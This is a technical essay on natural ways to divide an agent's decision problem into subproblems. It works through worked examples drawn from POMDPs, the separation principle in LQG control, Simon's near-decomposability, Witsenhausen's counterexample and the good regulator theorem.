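# Natural ways of dividing an agent's problem into subproblems

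## What it means to divide an agent's problem

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Its problem is to choose well, by whatever measure of success applies to it. Agents usually break this problem into parts, work on the parts more or less separately, and combine the answers. Researchers who study agents ask which divisions keep appearing, and whether they are features of the problem itself or only of the particular agent solving it.

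John Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants milk for coffee and has none. The person has to drive to the store, find the milk inside it, and at some point earn the money to pay. They can drive without thinking about the shelves, and earn money without thinking about the road. Wentworth uses "factorization" to mean breaking a problem into subproblems that one can solve mostly independently. A *factoring* consists of the subproblems plus a rule for combining their solutions (earn, drive, find, pay). The subproblems are not fully independent, because the driver has to know which store sells milk and the shopper has to arrive with enough cash. The *interface* is the information that must pass between subproblems for their solutions to fit together.

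Wentworth describes factorization as "a dual in some sense" to modules. A factorization divides the problem, whereas a *module* is a part of the solver that is densely connected inside and sparsely connected to the rest, like an organ in a body or a department in a company. A solver's modules need not match the subproblems. One person with one brain can run the whole milk errand, and a company can have departments that correspond to no sensible division of its work. Whether evolution and training tend to produce modules that do match is an empirical question.

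He also conjectures an order in which the features of agents arise. Selection, natural or artificial, first favours systems that reliably bring about some outcome. These systems work in domains that have natural factorings, and modules arise from those factorings. Once the environment and the objective vary enough, selection favours world models, which are internal models the agent can use to predict probable consequences. It also favours a general-purpose search that finds new factorings as needed instead of relying on built-in ones. This is a rough sketch, and no one has proved it. It depends on the claim that problems have factorings before any solver works on them, and that claim can be examined separately.

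### A small problem to divide

Measuring what a division gains or loses requires a model of the undivided problem. The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Everything outside the agent is its environment, which is in some state $s$. When the agent takes an action $a$, it receives a reward with expected value $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. Only the current state and action affect what comes next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, and the best policy yields the most expected reward over time.

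In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) it receives only an observation $o$, whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and either way the game then restarts with the tiger behind a random door. The agent can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

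If the agent could see the tiger, this would be an MDP with a trivial policy of opening the other door. Since it can only listen, its policy has to depend on what it has heard. The *belief state* summarizes that history as the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door. One growl from the left raises this to 0.85, a second raises it to about 0.97, and a growl from the right cancels one from the left.

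Suppose the agent has one action remaining and assigns probability $p$ to the side where the tiger is more likely to be. Opening the opposite door is worth $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ on average. That beats the $-1$ for listening only when $p$ exceeds 0.9, which takes two growls from the same side. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the policy for an agent that starts at 50:50 and plays indefinitely, with later rewards discounted. This agent keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. When the researchers cut the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the required margin rose to five growls.

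### Three standards, and how they disagree

The strictest standard for a factoring is that it loses no value, which an *exact factoring* meets because optimal solutions of the parts combine into an optimal solution of the whole. A POMDP agent can be factored exactly into a state estimator, which updates the belief state after each new observation, and a policy, which chooses actions based on the belief state. The estimator passes only the belief state to the policy. If the estimator computes it correctly, no further fact about the past can raise the agent's expected reward.

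A more lenient standard allows some loss but limits it. For example, the estimator could pass on only the name of the more likely side, and the policy could open the other door. With one action left, this agent loses nothing when $p$ is at least 0.9. At 50:50, its expected reward is $-45$, whereas listening would give $-1$, so it loses 44 points, which is the largest possible loss. This is an *approximate factoring* with a bound, though a poor one. If the tiger's penalty is reduced from 100 points to 10, the expected reward for opening that door is never below 0, so listening is never the better last action and the same interface loses nothing. How much information has to cross a cut therefore depends on the rewards as well as the sensors.

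Neither standard covers the work of finding a solution, though reducing that work is the usual reason for dividing a problem. The exact split of the POMDP doesn't reduce it much, because the policy now has to cover a continuum of beliefs, and decision processes over continuous spaces are very hard to solve in general. Even the tiger problem allows 27 two-step plans (one action now, and one for each of two possible observations) and more than 14 million four-step plans. The geometry of the problem helps somewhat, since only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for some belief, but that is a separate discovery from the split.

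The opposite case is a division that loses value and is still worth making. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, describe someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and has rarely made that trip. Walking first to a familiar café may add a few steps, but it makes the route much easier to work out. They score a subgoal $z$ from a starting point $s$ by adding the length $L$ of the path that a search algorithm finds to the time $t$ that the search takes, and counting both as costs:

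$$\text{score}(s,z)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,L+t\,],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ allows for algorithms that involve chance and may find a different path each time. Chaining the best subgoals gives a value for each trip, and averaging over the trips that the agent may have to make gives a value for the whole set of subgoals. Say the direct route takes 10 steps and 40 units of search, and the route by the café 12 steps and 15 units. The café then wins by $-27$ to $-50$, although anyone who counted only steps would reject it.

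Whether a subgoal reduces computation depends on the search algorithm. In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), Correa and colleagues had several algorithms cross a grid, with and without a subgoal halfway along the path. Breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away and so on, needed less computation with the subgoal. On an open grid, the number of squares within distance $d$ grows roughly as $d^2$, so two searches over half the distance examine about half as many squares as one search over all of it. A random walk needed more computation with the subgoal, because it often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint, and having to go there first adds wandering. The paper also includes a graph in which no subgoal makes breadth-first search more efficient, so the model selects none.

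### Much work behind a small answer

Rafael Harth has proposed distinguishing a real subproblem from an arbitrary stretch of work by the length of its solution, meaning whatever information about the subproblem the larger problem needs. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour makes progress, but comes away with half-formed ideas that nobody could summarise briefly. A player who works out how good a particular bishop move is may be able to state the result in one sentence, such as "the move is terrible". In a good decomposition, the subproblems take a lot of work to solve but have short solutions.

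His analogy is a software project of 900,000 lines that splits into three parts of 300,000. Each team writes its own part and needs just a specification of how to interact with the other two, so its task is only slightly harder than a free-standing project of 300,000 lines.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose the problem is to compute $f(a)$ and $f(b)$, two long strings of bits, and then XOR them position by position. The obvious subproblems are $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. Their solutions can be arbitrarily long, yet the division seems perfectly good because combining them is easy. The commenter preferred to judge a decomposition by the total work it requires, including writing the inputs for each subproblem and any work that several subproblems repeat. Harth replied that one subproblem could instead be the first halves of both strings and the other the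 second halves, which would make each answer half as long. He conceded that whether these subproblems are any harder depends on $f$.

That concession seems to favour the commenter. If computing half of $f(a)$ takes as much work as computing all of it, the cut with the shorter answers doubles the work. Short answers are a good sign of a subproblem, since every item carried across burdens a solver with little working memory, but they are a proxy for total effort. The score that Correa and colleagues use is one measure of total effort, but it is also incomplete, because it counts the search towards each subgoal and leaves out the effort of deciding which subgoals to have.

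### Watches, safes and rooms

The argument that the world itself favours divisible problems goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the telephone rings, any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in a single run. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so each watch takes 111 small assemblies.

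Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without an interruption, which has probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 44 in a million by Simon's figure. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about nine in ten, so Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, 20 times as much as Hora, who loses about 5. But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, while Tempus completes only one. Simon multiplies $20{,}000 \times 20 / 111$ and concludes that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

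The figure is about twice too high. Most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so his average attempt uses nearly 10 parts instead of 5. Completing an unbroken run of $n$ parts takes $(0.99^{-n}-1)/0.01$ placements on average. That gives about 2.3 million placements per watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio close to 2,000. Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and the correction doesn't weaken his argument that complex things arise far faster where stable intermediate forms exist.

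Simon's watch example is about building an object, but he has a better example for solving a problem, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to go through half of the $100^{10}$ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about $10 \times 50 = 500$ trials. The defective lock makes the problem divisible because each click shows that one dial is correct, whatever the positions of the others.

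Few real problems come apart as cleanly as the clicking safe. More often the parts affect one another a little, and for this situation Simon introduced the term *near-decomposability*. Picture a well-insulated building with two rooms, each divided by a thin partition into two cubicles. Heat passes easily through the partition and slowly through the wall between the rooms. Let each cubicle's next temperature be a weighted average of all four current ones, with the weights in the rows of

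$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.59&0.40&0.005&0.005\\0.40&0.59&0.005&0.005\\0.005&0.005&0.59&0.40\\0.005&0.005&0.40&0.59\end{pmatrix}.$$

The couplings within the two diagonal blocks are strong, and all the others are weak. If the cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in the second at 12 and 8, then after three steps both cubicles in the first room are within a tenth of a degree of 24.6, and both in the second are near 10.4. A prediction that ignored the heat passing through the wall between the rooms would have been 25 and 10, which is close. After 100 steps that prediction is useless, because the rooms are at about 18.5 and 16.5 and approaching a common temperature of 17.5.

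One thermometer per room is enough to follow the slow drift, though. The first room's new average is 0.99 of its old average plus 0.01 of the other room's, regardless of which cubicle started out warmer. This summary is exact here because the numbers are so symmetrical, but in general it is an approximation. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, treated the general case. As the links between blocks approach zero, one can represent the system as a set of independent subsystems, which govern the short run, plus an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem, which governs the long run. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, later proved their account of how the powers of such a matrix behave.

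The method has known limits. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between blocks and to the blocks' internal structure, which is the sort of bound the lenient standard requires. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* adds that, according to much of the numerical work, the aggregate description works well when the blocks settle internally long before the whole system does. Using the method also requires finding the blocks. Deciding whether a suitable grouping exists for an arbitrary linear system is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

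A system can nearly decompose without the agent's decision problem doing so, because the rewards must separate too. Suppose an agent controls a heater in each of two rooms and earns a reward only when the rooms have the same temperature. Even if a thick wall lets little heat pass between them, the best way to run one heater depends on the temperature of the other room.

### What would show that a division is natural

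Simon raised the main doubt about his own thesis. We may understand the world because so much of it is hierarchical, or it may only look hierarchical because we can't understand the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth". Similarly, the way an agent divides a problem may reflect the agent's own limits. A *natural factoring* is one that the structure of the environment or task determines, regardless of the solver's peculiarities. A *convergent factoring* is one that different solvers, or one solver with different goals, reach independently. Convergence is evidence of naturalness, but solvers could also agree only because they share a limitation, such as a small working memory.

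A theorem is the best evidence that a division is natural. One theorem shows that splitting an agent into a state estimator and a policy loses nothing in any finite POMDP, whatever the rewards, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct. The result does not depend on the solver, so it does not guarantee that any actual solver will find the split or have the resources to use it.

Independent origins are more direct evidence about convergence. If evolution and a team of engineers divide a problem in the same way without copying each other, their shared problem is a likely cause. Independence is hard to establish, though, because engineers study animals, and related animals inherit their brains from common ancestors.

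One can also change the goal or the solver and see whether the division stays the same. Correa and colleagues did this on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, averaging over every pair of start and goal. When the solver was a random walk, the best subgoals tended to be the states with the most neighbours. When it was a depth-first search repeated with a growing depth limit, they tended to be the states that lie on the most shortest paths. Earlier studies used hand-picked graphs in which one or two states connect otherwise separate regions, and most models produced the same subgoals on them. Agreement on such graphs is therefore weak evidence that the models agree in general.

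## Steering with noisy sensors: estimating first, then acting

Suppose a boat has to hold its position beside a buoy while waves push it around. Its position sensor is noisy, and running the engine uses fuel. Control engineers usually build two devices for this, one that estimates where the boat is and one that decides how hard to push given that estimate. They could instead search for the best single rule for turning the whole record of sensor readings directly into engine commands. The *separation principle* is the theorem that, for a large class of such problems, the two devices together do as well as any rule. It is a clear demonstration that perception and action can be handled separately, though whether brains divide them this way is disputed.

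### The problem in one variable

Let $x$ be the boat's displacement from the buoy and $u$ the push from its engine. At each step the agent reads $y$ and chooses $u$, and the boat then moves to $x'$:

$$y = x + v,\qquad x' = ax + bu + w.$$

The sensor noise $v$ has variance $V$, and the disturbance $w$ from the waves has variance $W$. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, and independent from step to step. The agent knows $a$, $b$, $V$ and $W$, and remembers all its past readings and actions. It tries to minimize the long-run average of the cost per step, $qx^2 + ru^2$. Engineers call this the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem, after its linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

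Start with an agent that sees $x$ exactly. Suppose that being at $x$ adds $Sx^2$ to its total cost from now on, for some number $S$. It should then choose $u$ to minimise the cost of this step plus $S$ times the square of the next displacement. Completing the square gives

$$qx^2 + ru^2 + S(ax+bu)^2 = Sx^2 + (r+b^2S)(u+Lx)^2,\qquad L=\frac{abS}{r+b^2S},$$

provided that $S$ satisfies the *Riccati equation*

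$$S = q + a^2S - \frac{a^2b^2S^2}{r+b^2S}.$$

Only the last square contains $u$, and it is zero when $u=-Lx$. So when the agent observes $x$ exactly, the best rule is to push against the displacement in fixed proportion to it.

With a noisy sensor the agent doesn't know $x$. Let $\hat{x}$ be its average estimate given everything it has read and done, and $e = x-\hat{x}$ the error, with variance $\Sigma$. Since $e$ averages to zero given the data, the expected square is

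$$\mathbb{E}(u+Lx)^2 = (u+L\hat{x})^2 + L^2\Sigma.$$

The agent's best push is $u=-L\hat{x}$, with the same $L$ as before, provided the agent has no influence over $\Sigma$.

### Why the controls drop out of the error

Having chosen $u$, the agent predicts that the boat will be at $a\hat{x}+bu$. The boat will really be at $ax+bu+w$. The difference is $ae+w$, because the push has moved the boat and the prediction by the same amount. The next reading $y'$ differs from the prediction by $ae+w+v'$, and again $u$ is absent. The *Kalman filter* corrects the prediction by a fraction $K$ of that surprise:

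$$\hat{x}' = a\hat{x}+bu + K\,(y'-a\hat{x}-bu),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+V},$$

where $P$ is the variance of $ae+w$. After the correction, the error has variance $\Sigma = PV/(P+V)$, and the next prediction error has variance

$$P' = a^2\frac{PV}{P+V}+W.$$

This second Riccati equation contains no $u$, so the agent can estimate its position equally well however it pushes. The condition is therefore met, and the optimal strategy is to feed the Kalman filter's estimate to the full-sight controller.

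The two designs have little in common. The filter's gain $K$ depends on $a$, $W$ and $V$, and the controller's gain $L$ on $a$, $b$, $q$ and $r$. Both need a correct model of the dynamics, but the filter can be tuned without knowing the price of fuel, and the controller without knowing the quality of the sensor. They also exchange only two numbers. The filter sends the estimate $\hat{x}$ to the controller, which sends back the push $u$ because the filter needs it to make its prediction. The filter doesn't have to send $\Sigma$, the size of the uncertainty.

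Acting on an estimate as if it were the truth is called *certainty equivalence*. It is a stronger property than separation, which means that an agent can estimate first and then act on the estimate without loss. Certainty equivalence adds that the agent can choose its actions by the same rule it would use if it could see the true state.

The cancellation is harder to justify in continuous time, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) explain in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*. The readings depend on the pushes, and a nonlinear rule makes both non-Gaussian. A proof therefore has to show that no nonlinear rule gets more information out of the readings. Many early proofs assumed this without proving it, and a widely used textbook proved the principle for linear rules and then claimed it in general. Any delay between reading and acting, however short, removes the difficulty,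 and discrete-time models have such a delay built in. For continuous time, Georgiou and Lindquist prove the principle for every rule whose feedback loop has exactly one solution for each possible course of the noise.

### Two gains, worked out apart

When $a=b=q=r=1$ and both noise variances are 1, the filter's equation settles where $P = P/(P+1)+1$, which simplifies to $P^2=P+1$. The controller's equation becomes $S^2=S+1$. The positive solution to both is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so both gains are $1.618/2.618$, or about 0.618.

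If the agent predicts a displacement of 3 and the sensor reads 5, the filter moves the estimate 0.618 of the way from the prediction to the reading, which gives 4.24. The controller then pushes with $-0.618\times 4.24=-2.62$.

Raising the sensor's noise variance $V$ to 4 changes the filter's equation to $P^2=P+4$, so $P$ is about 2.56 and the gain falls to $2.56/6.56$, or 0.39. The controller's equation doesn't contain $V$, so the rule for turning estimates into pushes is unchanged. With the same prediction and reading as before, the estimate is now 3.78 and the push is $-2.34$. The agent pushes less because it gives the reading less weight.

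| Sensor noise variance | Filter gain | Controller gain | Error variance after a reading | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 0 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 2.236 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.618 | 1.562 | 3.180 |

The average cost is $SW+(r+b^2S)L^2\Sigma$. The first term is the average cost due to the waves when the agent sees perfectly, and the second is the cost added by imperfect sight. With these numbers the factor in front of $\Sigma$ is exactly 1, so each row's cost is 1.618 plus its error variance.

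The separation principle depends least on the Gaussian assumption. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves the principle for an arbitrary distribution of the initial state, and attributes it to linear dynamics, linear observations and quadratic cost. Gaussian noise makes the filter easy, because a mean and a variance then describe the whole belief.

The theorem also assumes a correct model and enough memory. A filter and a controller that are optimal for the assumed $a$ and $b$ may work badly together when the true values differ slightly, so engineers check the stability of the combined system separately. If the hardware can store fewer numbers than the state has variables, the best controller that fits no longer splits into a filter and a regulator that engineers can design independently.

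### When the whole distribution has to cross

Most problems are neither linear nor quadratic, but a weaker form of the separation survives in every finite POMDP: the lossless split into a state estimator and a policy, with the belief state as the interface. Karl Johan Åström established this in 1965. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s')\;\propto\; \Pr(o\mid a,s')\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

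If two different histories lead to the same belief $b$, each action has the same expected reward after either history, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. After that action, each possible observation also has the same probability and leads to the same new belief. Working backwards from the last step shows that the two histories have the same value and the same best action, so the agent can forget which one occurred. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) accordingly states the separation principle for an estimate that consists of the whole distribution.

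Certainty equivalence, by contrast, usually fails. A robot that is equally likely to be 2 metres or 8 metres along a corridor, with a door at each place, has an average position of 5 metres, where there is only wall. Passing on a single most likely position is no better, since it omits the other, equally likely one. The LQG agent can ignore its uncertainty because, under a quadratic cost, uncertainty adds the same amount to the cost of every push, whereas in the two-door tiger problem it changes which action is best.

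A policy is much harder to specify when the agent can't see its position. On a map of 100 squares, an agent that sees its position needs a policy with 100 entries, while one that has a belief over those squares needs a policy covering about 43 trillion beliefs, even if it rounds all probabilities to multiples of 0.1. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, notes that a large number of states often forces planners to use approximations.

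### How much a shorter summary can lose

Åström's argument relies on just two properties of the belief: it predicts the reward of each action, and it predicts its own next value. Any other summary of the history with both properties would do equally well. Subramanian and colleagues used this in 2022 to define an *approximate information state*, a summary that has both properties up to some error. Suppose that predicting the reward from the summary instead of the full history costs at most $\varepsilon$ in accuracy, and that the predicted distribution of the next summary is off by at most $\delta$. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay, and let $\kappa$ measure how steeply the value changes between nearby summaries. The error $\alpha$ in the estimated value of an action then obeys

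$$\alpha \le \varepsilon + \gamma\kappa\delta + \gamma\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\kappa\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that plans on the summary alone loses at most $2\alpha$. The factor is 2 because the agent may both overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 2 points. With $\gamma=0.99$ the limit rises to 20, so the guarantee weakens quickly for agents that look far ahead. The limit can also be much higher than the actual loss. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at 50:50 and opens a door once one side leads by two growls can remember only the current lead, from $-2$ to $2$, without losing any reward. But these five values group a lead of two, where opening the safer door is worth 6.7 points on average, with larger leads, where it is worth up to 10. The reward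 error $\varepsilon$ is therefore well above zero, even though the agent never reaches those larger leads.

A parallel theory covers agents that have no probabilities and guard against the worst case. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) compares the set of pairs of cost and next summary that are possible given the full history with the set that are possible given the summary. The summary qualifies if every point of either set lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point of the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) also proves a bound on the loss, but leaves open how to construct summaries that do better than a coarse rounding of the state in particular applications. A designer can therefore use the bounds to check whether a given summary is good enough, but they are much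 less help in finding one.

### Actions that gather information

Suppose that a mechanic may have connected the boat's engine backwards, so that $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For simplicity let the agent see its position exactly. The average of $b$ is zero, and an agent that treats this average as the truth concludes that pushing does nothing. It never pushes, so it never finds out. The cancellation has failed here, because a prediction based on an estimate $\hat{b}$ is wrong by

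$$ae+(b-\hat{b})u+w,$$

which contains the push.

If the waves have variance 1, one push of 0.1 lets the agent identify the sign of $b$ correctly 54% of the time, and one push of 2 does so 98% of the time. Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* in 1960 for problems in which each action both steers the system and helps the agent learn about it. The best push balances steering and learning, and may be larger than steering alone would justify because the agent can use what it learns on every later step.

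Uncertainty about $b$ matters even when there is no time left to learn. Suppose $b$ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the agent chooses one last push $u$ to minimize the expected value of $(x+bu)^2+u^2$. If it knew that $b=1$, it would choose $u=-x/2$. Because it doesn't, a larger push also adds a larger random error, and the best choice is $u=-x/3$. The agent therefore needs the variance of $b$ as well as the estimate.

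An action can also change the sensor. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) changes only the sensor in the LQG problem, making its reading $y=(c_0+c_1u)x+v$. A robot that has to touch an object to perceive it is a rough example. If $c_0=0$ and the initial estimate is zero, the standard controller chooses $u=0$. The sensor then returns pure noise, so the estimate and $u$ both stay at zero however far the state drifts.

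They also solve a two-step case in which the standard push can switch the sensor off exactly. With $a=b=c_1=1$, all cost weights and the sensor noise variance equal to 1, and a belief with mean 1 and variance 4, the standard push is $-0.6$, which switches the sensor off if $c_0=0.6$. By their formulas, the part of the expected cost that depends on this push is then 2.60, but it falls to 2.21 if the agent pushes with either $-0.16$ or $-1.04$. The standard push is a local maximum of the cost, and the best action is to push either less or more than that. In their numerical tests, the standard push was optimal when it was far from the push that switches the sensor off. They also prove that the estimation error stays bounded under any controls if the part of the sensor that no action can cancel is enough to track the state.

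This is consistent with Åström's theorem, because an unknown $b$ is another hidden part of the state, and a belief over $x$ and $b$ together is enough for optimal action. But the designs of the estimator and the controller are no longer independent. To choose a push, the controller has to account for how the estimator will respond to the readings that the push makes possible.

### Costs that change what to estimate

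So far the agent has minimised the average of its total cost $C$. An agent that is more concerned about very bad outcomes might instead minimise the average of $\exp(C/4)$, which gives large totals extra weight. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a future cost raises this objective more in scenarios where past costs were already high. The agent doesn't know its past costs exactly, because they depended on positions that it never observed exactly. Its estimator therefore has to give more weight to scenarios in which those costs were high.

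Suppose the belief about $x$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and this step costs $x^2$. Multiplying the density by $\exp(x^2/4)$ gives

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\tfrac{x^2}{4}\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{(x-2)^2}{4}\Big),$$

which is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2. The controller needs this distribution, whose centre is twice as far from the buoy as the agent's honest estimate. If the step costs $2x^2$ instead, the average of $\exp(C/4)$ is infinite whatever the agent does.

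The problem can still be divided exactly into estimation and control, because the agent can carry a belief over both the position and the cost so far. But in the compact version, the estimator's output now depends on $q$, so a designer can't tune the estimator without knowing the costs.

### Two controllers without a shared memory

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that looks simpler than the boat. Two controllers act once each on a single number $x_0$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and moves it to $x_1$, for a penalty of $k^2(x_1-x_0)^2$. The second sees only $x_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. It subtracts its best guess of $x_1$, which carries no penalty, and the team is penalized by the square of the remainder. The dynamics are linear and the penalties are quadratic, so the problem differs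 from LQG only in that the second controller doesn't know what the first one saw.

The standard parameters are $k=0.2$ and $\sigma=5$. If the first controller uses a linear rule that keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the number, the cost is

$$(1-\alpha)^2+\frac{25\alpha^2}{1+25\alpha^2}.$$

The cost is lowest, at 0.96, for two values of $\alpha$, about 0.04 and 0.96. With one, the first controller incurs a cost to remove nearly all of the number. With the other, it leaves the number almost unchanged, so the noise in the second controller's sensor has its full effect.

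Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves every positive number to $+5$ and every negative number to $-5$. The second controller can nearly always tell these apart through noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its error is close to zero and almost all of the team's cost comes from the moves. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed both costs and found 0.96 for the best linear rule and 0.404 for Witsenhausen's. The first controller is using its action to send a message, and more levels can lower the cost of sending it because numbers then have less far to move. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list a two-step rule (two levels on each side of zero) at 0.190. Their own rule, with five slightly sloped steps on each side, reaches 0.16692, less than a fifth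 of the linear cost. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, builds on another search algorithm that he credits with the best-known results. The gains have become tiny, however, with the lowest listed cost falling by less than 0.0004 between 2001 and 2014.

The problem is difficult only because the second controller lacks the first one's observation. Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that if the second controller also has that observation, a linear rule is optimal again and the cost is zero. The first controller does nothing, and the second, which knows $x_0$, cancels it exactly. More generally, Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal for Gaussian teams with quadratic costs if each member knows everything known to those whose actions affect its observations. A single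 agent with perfect memory always meets this condition, but one that forgets does not, and it may gain by arranging the world so that it can later observe what it has forgotten.

Nobody has found the optimal rule for the standard parameters, and Lu and Li claim to show why. For each $\sigma$ they give a threshold for $k$ above which the linear rule is optimal. The threshold is zero up to $\sigma=\tfrac12$, then rises towards 2. At $\sigma=5$ it is about 1.98, far above the standard $k=0.2$. They argue that below the threshold, no optimal first rule belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions that includes every rule with finitely many straight pieces. If they are right, none of the step rules is exactly optimal, although some may come arbitrarily close. Their numerical search over 192 parameter pairs found rules that beat the linear rule at 39 of them, all below the threshold. The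 theorem needs independent checking, because the paper is a recent preprint and Lu and Li used AI tools to expand their arguments into detailed derivations, in which they invite readers to report problems.

Zhu and Başar also study longer chains, in which every later controller sees only a noisy version of what its predecessor left. Each controller in the middle has to decode a message and write the next one with the same action. If all the controllers use linear rules, a single variance summarizes everything the next one needs to know about the chain's history, and finding the best gains becomes a small planning problem over that one number, whereas with nonlinear rules the whole shape of the distribution matters. Even with linear rules, they found parameter values for three controllers at which the cost has three local minima, and the best linear rule jumps from one minimum to another at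 two values of the initial variance.

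## Agents that can pursue many goals: whether they must predict

The Kalman filter works by predicting the boat's next position from dynamics that an engineer built into it. Other capable systems have no such model. A learner can reach a good policy by trial and error, and artificial-life researchers have made many simple agents that do their tasks without any apparent internal model. If every sufficiently capable agent had to predict, then separating prediction from choice would be a strong candidate for a natural way to divide an agent's problem. Two theorems, one from 1970 and one from 2025, address whether agents must predict.

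### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that sees the state $S$ of a system and responds with an action $R$. State and response together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator keeps the outcome as steady as possible, which they measured by its entropy,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z \Pr(z)\log \Pr(z).$$

The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

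A regulator isn't optimal if, in some state, it picks at random between two responses with different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. If the two responses have the same outcome, randomising gains nothing, and a simpler regulator would use only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state, $R=h(S)$. Conant and Ashby count this mapping $h$ as a model of the system.

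This is a very weak sense of "model", because $h$ may be constant. A shutter that is always closed keeps a room equally dark in all weather, so it is an optimal regulator of the light, but it carries no information about the weather. The regulator in the theorem also sees the whole state, so it has nothing to infer or predict, and the steady outcome it produces may be terrible. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the theorem to partly random outcomes but does not change what counts as a model.

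John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator sees only some data about the state, and must store what it needs from that data in a memory before it learns which of several games it is playing. If the games are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the state, some game requires different actions, then the smallest memory that allows optimal play in every game has to hold the probability distribution over states given the data.

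In the two-door tiger problem, for example, suppose the agent listens first and learns the tiger's penalty $c$ only afterwards, with one action left. Opening the safer door is better than listening again when the agent's probability $p$ that the door is safe exceeds $(c-1)/(c+10)$. If the penalty is always 100 points, this threshold is 0.9, and the agent needs to remember only which side has produced more growls and whether $p$ is above 0.9. It can forget whether that side is ahead by two growls or three. Those leads correspond to probabilities of 0.970 and 0.995, so the difference matters if the penalty is 540 points, which raises the threshold to 0.98. The agent should then open the door with a lead of three but listen again with a lead of two. If the penalty can take any value, the agent can't merge any two beliefs above one half without risking a worse choice. A single goal therefore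 lets an agent discard most of what it has learned about the world, which it can't do if it may face a wide range of goals.

### A theorem about sequences of goals

Wentworth's repair concerns beliefs about a hidden state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to dynamics, the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, and its policy is deterministic.

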